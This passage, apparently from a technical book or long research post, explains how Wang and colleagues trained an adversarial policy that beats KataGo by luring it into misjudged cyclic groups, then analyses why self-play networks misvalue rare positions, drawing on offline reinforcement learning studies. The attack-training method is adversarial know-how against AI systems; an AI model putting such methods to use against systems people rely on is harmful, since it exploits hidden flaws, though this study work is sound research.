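An exploiter learns to choose such replies. Wang and colleagues trained one against KataGo's strongest well-tested network of 2022, and it learned to bring about large cyclic groups and capture them. Its only special access was that it could run KataGo's network on any position. It could not read or change the network's parameters. Anyone who downloads KataGo has at least this much access.

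### Training against a frozen victim

In self-play, one network learns from the moves of both sides. Wang and colleagues instead had a fixed copy of KataGo, the victim, play one side. They trained the exploiter's network only on positions where the exploiter was to move, so that it would not learn to imitate the victim. The exploiter's network had 6 blocks of layers, compared with the victim's 40, and started from random parameters. Starting from a copy of KataGo's parameters would have broken the rule about access, and might have produced another strong Go player instead of one that looks for weaknesses.

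They also changed the tree search. An ordinary search assumes that the opponent picks moves the same way the program does. The exploiter's search uses the usual scoring formula only on its own turns. On the victim's turns, it samples a move from the probabilities given by the victim's network. The averages *V(c)* and the counts *N(c)* leave out positions where the victim is to move, unless the game has ended.

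Suppose a move sets a trap, which wins (+1) if the victim ignores it and loses (−1) if the victim plays the one correct reply. An ordinary search that finds this reply uses most of its passes on it and rates the trap close to −1. If the victim's network gives the reply a probability of only 1%, the exploiter's search rates the trap at 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1) = 0.98. The exploiter's search can therefore rate a move highly even though it is bad against good play, and the exploiter learns to play it.

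This search assumes the victim plays without searching. Wang and colleagues also built a version that runs the victim's full search each time the victim makes a move in the tree, but this multiplies the computation by the victim's number of visits. They used the faster version for training and most of their tests.

A randomly initialized network loses almost every game against a strong opponent, so it has almost no wins to learn from. Wang and colleagues therefore trained their exploiter first against an early, weak KataGo network and moved on to a later one whenever the exploiter won more than half its games. Once the exploiter reached the final network, they increased the victim's search in steps from 2 visits to 131,072 and raised the required win rate to 75%. KataGo's extra training targets, such as the final owner of each point, also helped because a network can learn from them even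 when it loses.

The first exploiter trained in this way won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It secured one corner and scattered stones across the rest of the board, where KataGo was far ahead. KataGo then passed, the exploiter passed too, and the automatic scoring gave KataGo nothing for areas that still contained enemy stones. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its final move, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% in every game and predicted a winning margin of 134.5 points on average. Wang and colleagues conjecture that these games were very different from KataGo's self-play games. The exploiter's own network predicted the results almost perfectly, so neural networks can learn to judge such positions. This strategy largely stopped working when KataGo searched as few as 16 positions per move.

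Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stops KataGo from passing until its only remaining moves are inside territory it cannot lose. The first exploiter lost all 1,000 games against the patched program, so they trained a second exploiter against it.

About two fifths of the way through its training, the second exploiter used an attack that only sometimes involved loops. It gave up most of the board, lured KataGo into forming a large group with few liberties, and surrounded that group with kos and single stones in atari. This attack beat KataGo without search but almost never worked when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits. Somewhat later, the exploiter switched mainly to attacking cyclic groups, and near the end of training it began to beat KataGo with search. Wang and colleagues had not known about the weakness beforehand, and nobody had known that an opponent could exploit it consistently.

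### One game, move by move

Kellin Pelrine, a 6-dan player on the team, analysed a typical game shown on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. KataGo plays Black, with the passing rule and 1,600 visits per move, and the exploiter plays White.

White's first moves are odd and weak. By move 9, KataGo's estimated chance of winning is above 90%, and according to Pelrine, a human in the same position in a high-level match would also have a large advantage.

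At move 20, White starts to build a small group in one quarter of the board. The group looks dead by normal standards. Elsewhere White plays low, mostly on the second and third lines from the edge, and leaves the centre to Black. Pelrine suspects this helps White later, because Black becomes so strong in the centre that ignoring moves there seems safe.

From move 74, White uses the seemingly dead stones to begin an encirclement that takes more than 100 moves. Meanwhile, Black's stones in the top left form a loop that isn't connected to Black's other stones. The board now has the same three layers as the constructed example.

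Black can still save the ring at move 189 and win by a huge margin. The saving move is simple, and Pelrine thinks even someone who has played for only a few months might find it. KataGo plays a different move, and after that the ring cannot escape. The game continues for another 109 moves, but Black has no chance to recover.

### The moves that KataGo supplies

The attack depends on general tendencies in KataGo's play that can appear in many different sequences of moves. It therefore doesn't need one exact reply at each of the 95 turns KataGo took in the first 189 moves of this game.

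Two of these habits, surrounding a weak enemy group and connecting one's own stones, are usually good play. When Pelrine later used the attack against KataGo himself, he set up a position in which filling the last gap in the loop was Black's best move. Forming a cyclic group is therefore not a mistake in itself, and an opponent can set up positions where sound moves lead to one.

KataGo also tends to leave the loop undefended while White surrounds it. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a guide to the attack for human players, says that the program will play elsewhere as they take away the group's liberties, often making the small, slack moves that DeepMind's AlphaGo used to make when it estimated that it was far ahead. Such moves are harmless if the lead is real, but here the lead depends on a group that is about to die.

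A weaker program can do better at this point. As the exploiter improved against KataGo's later networks during training, its win rate against a much earlier network fell. The early network made more defensive moves when it was ahead, as human beginners do, and some of these happened to save the group. Wang and colleagues don't think it judged the positions better.

The games that the exploiter lost also show how reliably it can steer KataGo. In all ten that Pelrine examined, KataGo had formed a cyclic group or was one stone short of one. In four games, the exploiter could have captured the group at once or on its next turn but let it escape, partly because its search modelled KataGo as playing without search and so overestimated how long KataGo would leave the group undefended. In the other six, KataGo captured part of the surrounding wall or connected the loop to another group. KataGo may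 have recognised the danger, but Pelrine notes that a player tidying up a won game could make the same moves.

### Win rates and the limits of search

The table gives the final exploiter's results. It used 600 visits per move throughout.

| KataGo's visits per move | Passing rule | Games | Exploiter's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | yes | 1,048 | 100% |
| No search | no | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | yes | 1,052 | 95.7% |
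| 4,096 | no | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | no | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | no | 50 | 72% |

The results without the passing rule show that the attack doesn't exploit a side effect of that rule. If the exploiter played each colour equally often, its 97.3% win rate means that KataGo's exploitability at 4,096 visits is at least 0.47, out of a maximum of 0.5. The win rates in the last two rows are less precise because each is based on 50 games, and the true rate at ten million visits could plausibly be from 58% to 84%. All these results are for the 2022 network. KataGo has since trained on cyclic positions, but Tseng and colleagues found new cyclic attacks that beat the retrained networks too.

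Training the exploiter took about 2,223 days of computing on one V100 graphics processor, roughly 14% of what Wang and colleagues estimate for KataGo. The exploiter trained on far fewer games, about 1 million compared with KataGo's 57 million, because each game against a victim with a large search budget takes a lot of computing. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computing, won 94% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

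For most of a lost game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate then collapses, often just one move before the capture. In some games it swings wildly first. The exploiter's own estimates of the same games are less confident and change much more slowly. *Adversarial policies in Go* presents ten games at 4,096 visits, of which the exploiter won eight, by 47.5 to 133.5 points, and lost two, by 155.5 and 231.5 points. Its losses are large because it gives up so much of the board that a failed attack leaves it with very little.

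More search helps KataGo, but the exploiter's lower win rate doesn't prove that KataGo judges cyclic groups better. The exploiter models KataGo as playing without search, and this model becomes less accurate as KataGo searches more. KataGo might also form fewer cyclic groups when it searches more.

Wang and colleagues therefore tested the judgement directly. Pelrine took ten games that KataGo, using 1,600 visits, had lost to an earlier version of the exploiter, and found the last position in each from which KataGo could still have won. With 500,000 visits, KataGo chose a winning move in eight of the ten positions.

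The final exploiter, which had trained against victims with far more search, set traps that took more moves to complete. In 25 of the games that KataGo lost to the earlier version, its last chance to avoid the capture came an average of 6.4 moves before it happened. In 25 games that KataGo lost to the final version while playing at ten million visits, the average was 8.4. Each extra move multiplies the number of continuations that KataGo has to search to find the capture.

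Wang and colleagues gave KataGo a billion visits in each of five positions from games it had lost at one million visits. Each position was again its last chance to win, and KataGo still chose a losing move in all five. These positions are harder than average because they came from games in which a large search had already failed.

### A novice-level player

The exploiter is a poor Go player by ordinary measures. Tony Wang, a novice, beat it by 36.5 points with one colour and 65.5 with the other. Wang and colleagues also let the public play it for a month on KGS, an online Go server, where it was ranked about 17 kyu after more than 2,300 games. That is a novice's rank, since kyu ranks count down from about 30 for beginners to 1, and the dan ranks of stronger amateurs begin above that.

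The test was slightly unfair to the exploiter, because its search used KataGo's network to predict its human opponents' moves. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of humans would have changed much, since the exploiter's attacks often fail even against other versions of KataGo. The exploiter beats KataGo and KataGo beats any human, but a human novice beats the exploiter, which would not happen if the exploiter had beaten KataGo by playing better Go.

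Strange play alone is not enough to beat KataGo. Wang and colleagues wrote several simple programs, including one that plays random legal moves, one that fills the board from the edge inwards, and one that mirrors KataGo's moves. Games against these programs also soon leave normal play, but none of the programs did well once KataGo had the passing rule or searched at least four positions per move. So KataGo still plays well enough in most unfamiliar positions to punish bad moves. The exploiter had to find a kind of position that KataGo both allows and badly misjudges.

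### Human players and other Go programs

Pelrine learned the attack by studying the exploiter's games, then used it without computer help. On KGS, he won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team and the strongest program available on the server at the time. According to the project's page *Human games*, he also captured the cyclic group in the game he lost, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. He also won after giving the program nine free stones at the start, an advantage that would let a top human player beat practically anyone.

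Pelrine also beat KataGo at 100,000 visits, following the same plan at a quicker pace. He had his inner group in place by move 36 and had surrounded the loop by move 122, and KataGo resigned at move 210. A person could hardly memorise a reply to everything KataGo might do, so his wins support the view that the weakness covers a broad kind of position rather than a particular arrangement of stones.

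Humans still have more trouble than the exploiter with the first half of the attack. A commenter on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, a post about the research, notes that most people have not practised keeping a particular program from accidentally interfering with the loop. But once humans have a winning position, they almost always close off the opponent's remaining chances, while the exploiter may leave some open.

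Wang and colleagues also tested the exploiter, without further training, against two other superhuman programs trained by self-play. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero, which searched up to 40,000 positions per move, and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, which searched 80,000. The best human players almost never beat these programs, so even a few wins by a novice-level player are remarkable. The exploiter's search was still predicting the moves KataGo would make, and these opponents kept playing different moves.

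Pelrine did much better than the exploiter against Leela Zero, winning 6 of 9 games at 4,096 visits and another at 100,000. Their results are hard to compare directly because the amounts of search differed, but a human can adjust when the program doesn't reply as expected. The exploiter's win rates may therefore be low because it steered these programs badly, not because they judge cyclic groups much better than KataGo does. Other players have since used the attack against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

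### A similar attack on AlphaZero

Timbers, Bard and colleagues developed a similar method at about the same time. In *Approximate Exploitability* (2022), they set out to estimate how exploitable programs are in games too large to solve for an exact best response. Poker researchers already had an approximate method, but it relied on poker-specific rules of thumb and a shallow search. Timbers and colleagues replaced these with a trained network and a deeper search so that the method would work in other games.

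Their exploiter's search also used the victim's network to predict the victim's moves, and they too increased the victim's search during training. In Go, the victim was a replica of AlphaZero that isn't publicly available. Wang and colleagues report that the exploiter won 90% of its games when the replica played without search and 65% when the replica used 800 visits.

The replica's strength is uncertain because it never played humans or KataGo. Wang and colleagues estimated its strength at 800 visits through chains of other programs, and their estimates ranged from about 300th in the world to slightly better than the best humans. The attack on KataGo is therefore the clearer case of an exploiter beating a superhuman program. Still, the replica had different code and its own training run, so exploitable weaknesses are not unique to KataGo. We can't tell from the win rates whether the replica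 lost through cyclic groups or another kind of position.

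## How often cyclic groups and other rare shapes occur

KataGo forms a large cyclic group in almost every game against the exploiter. Nobody appears to have published a count for its self-play games, although anyone can download them. The only figures are expert estimates by David Wu.

### Wu's estimate

In early 2023, Wu estimated that large loops "probably occur naturally in less than 0.1% of games". He excluded loops that are already strong or alive for other reasons, so all loops together may be considerably more common. For example, a wall of connected stones around a big central territory can form a large loop with dead enemy stones inside, but the opponent cannot capture it if it has two ordinary eyes.

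His evidence comes mainly from human play. In top professional tournaments and leagues, a notable case comes up only once every few years, and Go commentators usually treat it as news. Posting as lightvector in the Go forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, he added that professional games contain too few natural examples to train on easily.

The professional cases alone suggest a rate far below 0.1%. If professionals played 5,000 recorded games a year and one case was reported every three years, the rate would be one in 15,000, or about 0.007%. But commentators may overlook a loop that survives without incident or is captured in a game that was already lost. Wu's figure is an upper limit, high enough to allow for such cases.

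It is also uncertain how well human games represent KataGo's. Professionals and self-play programs prefer different openings and take different risks, and either group could produce more loops.

### What the seeded games imply

Wu's other argument is indirect. In mid-December 2022, KataGo's public training run began using positions that already contained a cyclic group as the starting point for some self-play games. The share of these games was 0.08% at first, according to Wang and colleagues, and later grew to a few tenths of a percent, according to Tseng and colleagues. Within two months, the network's predictions had changed greatly in many such positions. In one example from the forum thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, the probability of the correct move rose from 2% to 7.8% over three successive networks.

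The public run had already lasted two years by then, and its networks still misjudged loops badly. If ordinary games had contained as many useful examples as the seeded ones, they should have started to improve much earlier. Wu concluded that the natural rate must have been much lower than a few tenths of a percent.

This limits the number of useful examples more than the number of loops. People chose the seeded positions because the network misjudged them, but the network learns little from a natural loop that is safe anyway. A seeded game also starts with the loop in place, so more of its positions involve the loop than in a game where one forms at move 150. The natural rate of loops could therefore be closer to the seeded rate than the speed of learning suggests.

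The argument also assumes that enough examples would have corrected the misjudgement, so it is not independent evidence that rarity caused the misjudgement. It is consistent with Wu's figure of 0.1%, but it cannot be used to distinguish 0.05% from 0.005%.

### The scale of the shortage

At 0.1%, a million games would contain at most 1,000 with a large loop that is not already safe, and the 106 million games of KataGo's public run would contain at most about 106,000. But such positions make up a tiny share of the data each network trains on, and old games drop out of that data.

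The share of positions is smaller still. KataGo's public run has recorded about 51 rows of training data per game, or roughly one row for every five moves if a game lasts 250 moves. A loop that stays on the board for 50 moves provides about ten rows. If 1,000 games in a million contain such a loop, they provide about 10,000 of the 51 million rows, or 0.02%.

These examples also have to cover many tactically different cases. A loop may have no eye, a small eye or a large one, and eyes of four or more points behave differently in a capturing race. The group inside may be dead, alive or unsettled. The loop may be in a race with the surrounding wall, or it may only need to make eyes of its own. If loops are also divided into three sizes, these distinctions give 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 54 combinations, not counting differences in liberties or kos.

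| Rate of unsafe large loops | Games per million | Average per combination |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 18.5 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 1.9 |
| 0.001% | 10 | 0.2 |

Real cases would not be spread evenly, so some combinations would have far fewer examples than average. This would matter because a network that has learned one case may not be able to handle the others. Wu noticed that some cases took KataGo longer to learn than others after the seeding began. Tseng and colleagues likewise found that their networks did not generalize smoothly between different shapes of the inner group, although a human would find all of them about equally easy to defend against.

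### How to count cyclic groups

The data for a proper count is available. KataGo's earlier run, from December 2019 to June 2020, is a good source of self-play games because it used no outside data for its first 117 days. The current run is usable up to mid-December 2022, after which the seeded games would inflate the count. For human play, the *Database of Go Games* has more than 88,888 downloadable Japanese professional games.

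The count itself could go as follows:

1. Draw equal numbers of self-play and human games on the 19 by 19 board, and exclude games that start from a prepared position. KataGo also trains on other board sizes, where loops have more or less room to form.
2. After every move, find all connected groups.
3. For each group, start at the edge of the board and spread through every point that the group does not occupy, moving diagonally as well as along the lines. Any point that this never reaches lies inside a loop.
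4. Keep the loops that have enemy stones inside, and sort them by the number of points they enclose.
5. Remove the groups that are already safe.
6. Count each remaining loop once per game, and record how many moves it lasts.

The procedure needs diagonal steps because stones that touch only at their corners are not connected, so a ring with such a gap is not a cyclic group. It finds 12 enclosed points in the rectangular example from the introduction, and none in a solid square of four stones or in a group that closes off a corner using the board's edge. Nobody has fixed how big a "large" loop is, so the results should include counts for several minimum sizes.

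The hard part is deciding which groups are already safe. KataGo's rules define *pass-alive* groups, which the opponent cannot capture even if their owner passes on every turn. A computer can check this exactly, but the test is too strict because most living groups need their owner to answer some threats. For loops that fail it, the researchers would need expert players or a network that has trained on cyclic groups. An older KataGo network would be useless because it would misclassify many endangered loops as safe.

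A sample of 88,888 games would contain about 89 unsafe large loops if the rate were 0.1%, and about 9 if it were 0.01%. Chance would shift the first count by about 19 either way and the second by about 6, so these rates would be easy to tell apart. If the sample contained no such loops, the rate would very likely be below 0.004%.

Comparing the two samples would also show whether unsafe loops are rare because of self-play or because of Go itself. If human games contained many more of them, self-play would be missing positions that ordinary play produces. If the two rates were about equal, self-play would be no narrower than human play in this respect, and the loops would be rare because strong players of any sort seldom make them. Wu's remarks about professional games suggest the second explanation. Humans also seldom meet a large loop in danger, so their better judgement of loops cannot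 come from long practice with them.

### Two-headed dragons

Some of the professional cases are two-headed dragons, the loops that live with two false-looking eyes. Lin (2016), writing for the European Go Federation, describes one from a Korean league game on 20 August 2016. Kim Jiseok, playing White, ran a group around a living group of Choi Cheolhan's and connected it through two false eyes. Choi could not kill White's group and lost most of a large framework in the lower right, though he still won the game.

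Lin calls the two-headed dragon extremely rare and thinks most players will never see one in their own games. If a player who completes 5,000 games in a lifetime has a better than even chance of never seeing one, the rate must be below about 0.014% of games. Lin's remark is an impression, though, and a player who has never heard of the shape might not recognise it.

Writing as lightvector, Wu said that two-headed dragons were known some years before the attack on KataGo as positions that AlphaZero-style programs frequently misjudge. He meant that the programs are often wrong when the shape appears, and wasn't describing how often it appears. He also noted that cyclic groups are often alive. A program that overrates loops can therefore judge a two-headed dragon correctly for the wrong reason.

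### The Flying Dagger opening

Mi Yuting's Flying Dagger, named after a Chinese professional, is a long, complicated sequence of moves in one corner. It begins after one player invades the corner at the point three lines from each edge. Wu, writing as lightvector in *Flying dagger tesujis*, says it may be even more complex than the taisha and the avalanche, two older corner sequences. He adds that programs trained without help can have blind spots in some of its lines.

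Unlike large loops, the Flying Dagger is fairly common in human games. In *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, Wu warns that people sometimes play it and that KataGo's small, older networks can judge it very badly. Only the larger networks had been specially trained on it. If a network underrates one of the early moves, the later positions could be rare in self-play even though human players reach them regularly. Nobody seems to have compared how often the sequence occurs in self-play and in human games, although this would be much easier than counting loops. The sequence starts with nearly the same moves each time, so searching the game records for those moves in all four corners and both orientations would find it.

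The sequence's complexity could instead explain the errors. Even after seeing a position many times, a network might misjudge it if it depends on one exact move 20 turns later.

Igo Hatsuyoron 120, a historic Go problem, raises the same question in an extreme form. Jane Street, the trading firm that supported KataGo's development, reports in *Updates and a New Run* that modern programs all failed on it. KataGo then trained on it for a week, starting about 70% of its games from positions in the problem. Such an intricate full-board position would practically never arise in a normal game, but it is also exceptionally hard, so the programs' failure doesn't show how much of the difficulty comes from unfamiliarity.

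### Mirror Go

In mirror Go, one player copies each of the opponent's moves at the point directly opposite across the centre. If a self-play policy gave each mirrored move a probability of 10%, it would copy 30 moves in a row about once in 10<sup>30</sup> games. Even without a count, we can therefore be almost certain that ordinary self-play data contains no long mirror games.

Even so, Wang and colleagues' mirroring program did poorly once KataGo used a little search. A mirrored board is made of ordinary shapes that KataGo has encountered many times, and only their symmetrical arrangement is unusual. KataGo also has code that adjusts its play against mirroring opponents, which may have helped.

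### Common shapes that are rarely decisive

A shape can also appear regularly in self-play but almost never in circumstances where it decides the game. The superko rule is the clearest example. According to the notes on KataGo's opening books, naturally occurring positions rarely depend on which version of the ko or superko rule applies.

In the sequence Go players call "sending two, returning one", a player with one stone in atari adds a second stone next to it, and the opponent captures both by placing a single stone. If the player then captured that stone, the board would return to its position before the second stone was added, so the most common form of superko forbids the capture. Similar shapes turn up fairly often in ordinary games, but usually after a different order of moves, so the final capture repeats no earlier position and is legal. One of Tseng and colleagues' exploiters wins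 by setting up a situation in which superko does forbid the capture.

KataGo's network receives an input that marks moves forbidden by superko, but training does little to make it anticipate them. Suppose a shape that can lead to superko appears in 10,000 positions that would otherwise all be wins, and the superko rule turns ten of them into losses. If the network cannot distinguish those ten from the rest, training pushes its value estimate towards the average result, which is 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × (−1) = 0.998. It will then predict an almost certain win in all 10,000 positions, including the ten that are lost. More examples in the same proportions would not correct this, because the average would stay the same.

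A count of the shape alone would overstate how well the training data covers it. One has to count the positions where the rule changes the result, which requires evaluating each position with and without the rule. Games that actually repeat are easier to find. In the forum thread *Long cycles in AI play?* (2021), where "cycles" means repeated board positions, not loops of stones, Wu calls long repetitions "still fairly rare" in KataGo's games. He suggests downloading the records and searching for the result "Void", which marks a game that ended this way under rules without superko. The thread does not include a count. Human professionals have had a few dozen games declared void because of such repetitions. A search for void games would miss both the games in which a player avoided the repetition and all games played with superko.

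Ladders have a similar exception. In a ladder, one player chases a group diagonally across the board and keeps it in atari. If a stone in the path lets the group escape, the ladder is broken, and playing it out is normally a serious mistake. Very occasionally it is the right move, as in a famous game by the Korean professional Lee Sedol. In *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, Wu says that even KataGo's large networks may have some trouble with these cases, although hand-written code gives all its networks correct information about basic ladders. Ladders are among the first things a beginner learns, so a program could train on a vast number of them and still encounter very few broken ones worth playing out.

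## Value errors on states missing from the training data

A large mistake in a rare position adds very little to the loss that training minimises, because the loss is an average over the training data. If positions of kind *k* make up a share *d<sub>k</sub>* of the data, and the network's average loss on them is ℓ<sub>k</sub>(θ), training minimises

$$L(\theta) = \sum_k d_k\,\ell_k(\theta)$$

KataGo's loss for the value estimate, measured in *nats*, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the actual result. The loss is 0.01 nats if the network gave the eventual winner a 99% chance of winning, and 4.6 nats if it gave the eventual loser that chance.

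Suppose a network follows a rule that fails in one position out of 10,000, and that it is 99% confident of the wrong result there. The loss is 4.6 nats in that position, but this adds only 0.00046 nats to the average. A refinement that reduces the loss by 0.001 nats in every position lowers the average more than twice as much as fixing the mistake would. If the network has the capacity or training time for only one of the two, minimising the loss favours the refinement. The same is true with AlphaZero's squared error, which is 3.92 in the misjudged position and adds 0.00039 to the average. One position in 10,000 is a realistic frequency, since it is half of the 0.02% calculated above as a generous estimate for unsafe large loops.

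With enough capacity and training time, a network could improve its predictions for both common and rare positions, and rarity would only affect how long the improvement takes. Wu's original KataGo run used batches of 256 positions, so a kind of position that makes up one in 10,000 would appear in about one batch out of 39. Between those batches, training adjusts the network's parameters to fit other positions. If the kind never appears, the loss is the same whatever the network predicts for it, and the prediction is a by-product of parameters fitted to other positions.

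According to its methods page, KataGo divides half of each game's training weight equally among all fully searched positions and gives the other half to positions where the search's move choices differed most from the network's. In a game with 60 fully searched positions, one that accounts for a tenth of the total difference enters the data about 3.5 times, while one with no difference enters it 0.5 times on average. This helps when the search finds something the network missed. But if the search relies on the same wrong value estimates and picks the same moves, the position gets half its normal weight. KataGo also gives a little extra weight to surprising values, but this is experimental and unproven, according to the page.

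Batch normalization can also cause errors on rare positions. Many networks use it to rescale each internal signal by its average and spread over a batch of training examples. During play, the network uses stored averages. The developers of the chess program Leela Chess Zero found that these averages were wrong for signals that are almost always inactive but matter greatly when they appear, such as when a pawn is about to promote. KataGo seemed to have similar trouble with rare positions in which neither player can safely capture the other's group, and this trouble lessened in runs without batch normalization. The evidence for KataGo is anecdotal.

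### How Q-learning spreads errors

In some learning methods, a bad estimate for a missing state also damages the estimates for states that are in the data. Q-learning trains a function *Q*(*s*, *a*), the expected total reward after taking action *a* in state *s*. It doesn't wait to observe that total. After each step, it moves *Q*(*s*, *a*) towards the target

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Here *r* is the reward just received, *s*′ is the next state, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Training an estimate on other estimates in this way is called *bootstrapping*. The data contains the action *a*, but the maximum covers every action available in *s*′, including ones that nobody tried there.

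Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named the resulting fault *extrapolation error*. The network gives an unrealistic value to an action missing from the data, and the training target passes this value on to an action the data does contain. They point out that weighting the data differently can't help if the relevant states and actions are absent altogether.

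Taking the maximum of a network's action-value estimates can produce an overestimate even if the estimates are not too high on average. Suppose ten untried actions are equally good, and each estimate is independently 0.5 too high or 0.5 too low with equal probability. At least one estimate is too high in 1,023 out of 1,024 cases, and the maximum is then 0.5 above the true value.

A constant overestimate of 0.5 then accumulates. If *b<sub>k</sub>* is the total overestimate after *k* rounds of such updates, or *backups*, then

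$$b_{k+1} = \gamma\,(b_k + 0.5)$$

With γ = 0.99 and *b*<sub>0</sub> = 0, the overestimate is 0.495 after one backup, 4.7 after ten and 31.4 after a hundred. It approaches 0.5γ/(1 − γ) = 49.5. If the reward is at most 1 per step, no true value can exceed 100, so this limit is almost half the largest possible value.

A constant error raises value estimates only up to a limit, but an error proportional to the estimate can make a positive estimate grow forever. If the untried actions always look 2% better than they should and the discount factor is 0.99, each backup multiplies the old estimate by 0.99 × 1.02 = 1.0098 before adding the reward.

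Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, describe the accumulation more generally:

$$\zeta_k(s,a) \le \delta_k(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\zeta_{k-1}(s',a')\right]$$

The total error ζ after round *k* is at most the new error δ from that round plus the discounted error inherited from the next state. They expect δ to be large for missing states and actions, because training never directly reduces the error there. (This version adds the new error after discounting, so a constant 0.5 leads to 50 instead of 49.5.)

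### Learning from another agent's data

Between 2018 and 2021, several groups studied these errors in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed record of experience or from data that another agent collects. Fujimoto and colleagues used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and a learning algorithm called DDPG. It extends Q-learning to continuous actions by training a second network to choose the action with the highest estimated value. They trained a new agent, which never acted in the simulation except for testing, on three sets of data:

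- everything that another agent experienced during a million steps of training, with strong random noise added to its actions so that the data was varied;
- the experience of an agent that trained at the same time with less noise, and learned from exactly the same data as the new agent;
- a million steps from an agent that had already finished training.

In all three cases, the new agent did much worse than the agent that supplied the data. When both trained on identical data, the gap appeared in every trial, and only the new agent's value estimates became unstable. With the expert's data, the new agent soon began to choose actions that the expert never took and whose values it had overestimated. It failed to learn the task. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reports similar results on Atari games. When all the data came from one policy, existing algorithms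 did worse than that policy, and their value estimates were unstable.

More data of the same sort doesn't necessarily correct value errors. Kumar and colleagues trained an agent on expert data from HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The agent's actual returns were negative, but its value estimates were so large that the researchers plotted them on a logarithmic scale. Larger datasets did not remove this gap.

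Kumar and colleagues also traced how the errors spread in a small grid world, where the task was to get from the top-left corner to the bottom-left. The agent that supplied the data usually walked to the bottom-right instead. Ordinary Q-learning carried large errors from rarely visited squares into often visited ones. When the learner estimated only the value of the data-collecting agent's behaviour, the errors spread less, but the learner could not find a good route to the goal. As a compromise, Kumar and colleagues let the learner choose among all actions that appear reasonably often in the data.

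Fujimoto and colleagues likewise keep the learner close to the data. For deterministic problems with finitely many states, they prove that a version of Q-learning restricted in this way does at least as well as the agent that supplied the data, starting from any state in the data. This guarantee is for a single agent. In a game, the opponent can reach states outside the data at any time, which is why Cui and Du needed data on every reply to the equilibrium strategy.

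Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried to separate the two causes, missing data and bootstrapping. They trained pairs of agents on 57 Atari games. In each pair, the active agent played the game, and both agents learned from its experience, in the same order and with the same algorithm. Apart from which one played, the agents differed only in their initial random parameters.

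The passive agent generally failed to learn what the active one learned. Halfway through training, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of the states the active agent visited, averaged over all the games. Their values for the active agent's usual actions were similar, but their values for other actions differed more. In about 12 of the 57 games, the passive agent greatly overestimated some values, and the overestimates grew as training continued.

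Ostrovski and colleagues then trained the passive agent on targets computed by the active agent's network, so that it no longer bootstrapped from its own estimates. The overestimates disappeared, but the passive agent still failed in all but the easiest games. Bootstrapping therefore amplified the errors but was not their main cause.

Further tests suggest that the passive agent does worse because of missing data. It did better relative to the active agent when the active agent took more random actions. It also did much better when its network learned to copy all the active network's outputs, probably because these provided a target for actions that the active agent rarely took. Extra training on the same data made it worse. The gap between the agents shrank considerably when 10% to 20% of the data came from the passive agent's own play, and disappeared when half did.

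An experiment by Ostrovski and colleagues comes especially close to AlphaZero's value training. They copied a strong trained agent, kept the original's policy fixed, and continued to train the copy on the original's games. The copy learned to predict the rewards that followed each action, without bootstrapping. Its predictions were accurate for the original's usual actions but became inaccurate for unusual ones, and some were too high. When the copy chose actions by these estimates, its play collapsed.

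The Atari agent is only an indirect model of a Go program. It takes the action with the highest estimated value, so one badly overestimated action immediately changes what it does. AlphaZero has separate move probabilities and a search, and it keeps training on its own games. But a Go program facing an exploiter is in much the same situation as the passive agent, because another agent decides which states it has to evaluate.

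### AlphaZero's and KataGo's training targets

AlphaZero trains its value estimate on the final game result *z*, so it avoids Q-learning's practice of training estimates on other estimates. But it still has no training targets for positions missing from its self-play games.

The network learns its move probabilities from a search that uses its own values, so a good move that the search underrates can stay out of the training games. KataGo's methods page gives three examples in which an older network gave the correct move a probability of 0.008%, 0.03% and 0.11%. These were still higher than the probabilities of almost all the obviously bad moves, so KataGo now directs half of its exploration noise towards moves that stand out in this way.

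KataGo's value training also involves some bootstrapping. One output of the network, the main value head, predicts the final result. Since 2020, the network has also predicted three averages of the search's values over later turns:

$$(1-\lambda)\sum_{t' \ge t} \lambda^{\,t'-t}\; v_{\text{search}}(t')$$

The three averages use different values of λ, which give them time horizons of roughly 6, 16 and 50 turns on a 19 by 19 board. In an older setting, the final result had a weight of 1 in the loss, and the averages had weights of 0.125, 0.458 and 0.458, which together made up slightly more than half of the total. A test in late 2022 gave all four the same weight. The averages are less noisy than the result of a whole game, and they seem to make the main head slightly more accurate overall.

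Short-horizon value targets are less useful in positions that the search misjudges. Suppose the search's values are wrong for 20 turns and then become accurate. With a horizon of six turns, λ is about 5/6, and 97% of the target comes from the 20 wrong values. With a horizon of 50 turns, the share is about a third. The final game result, used as a target, includes none of them. The outputs trained on these targets share most of the network's layers with the main head, so the wrong values could also affect the main head, though the page reports no test of this for rare positions.

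During play, KataGo estimates the final result with its main head. Wang and colleagues describe the additional outputs as a way to speed up training, although KataGo's search has also used an estimate of the network's short-term error since 2021.

KataGo avoids another form of bootstrapping by not resigning its training games. If a program resigned whenever its value estimate was very low, the network would learn to predict results determined by that estimate. KataGo instead plays such games to the end with faster searches and gives their positions less weight. The results then come from finished games, but lopsided positions have less influence on training. These probably include positions like those in the exploiter's games, where KataGo often estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%.

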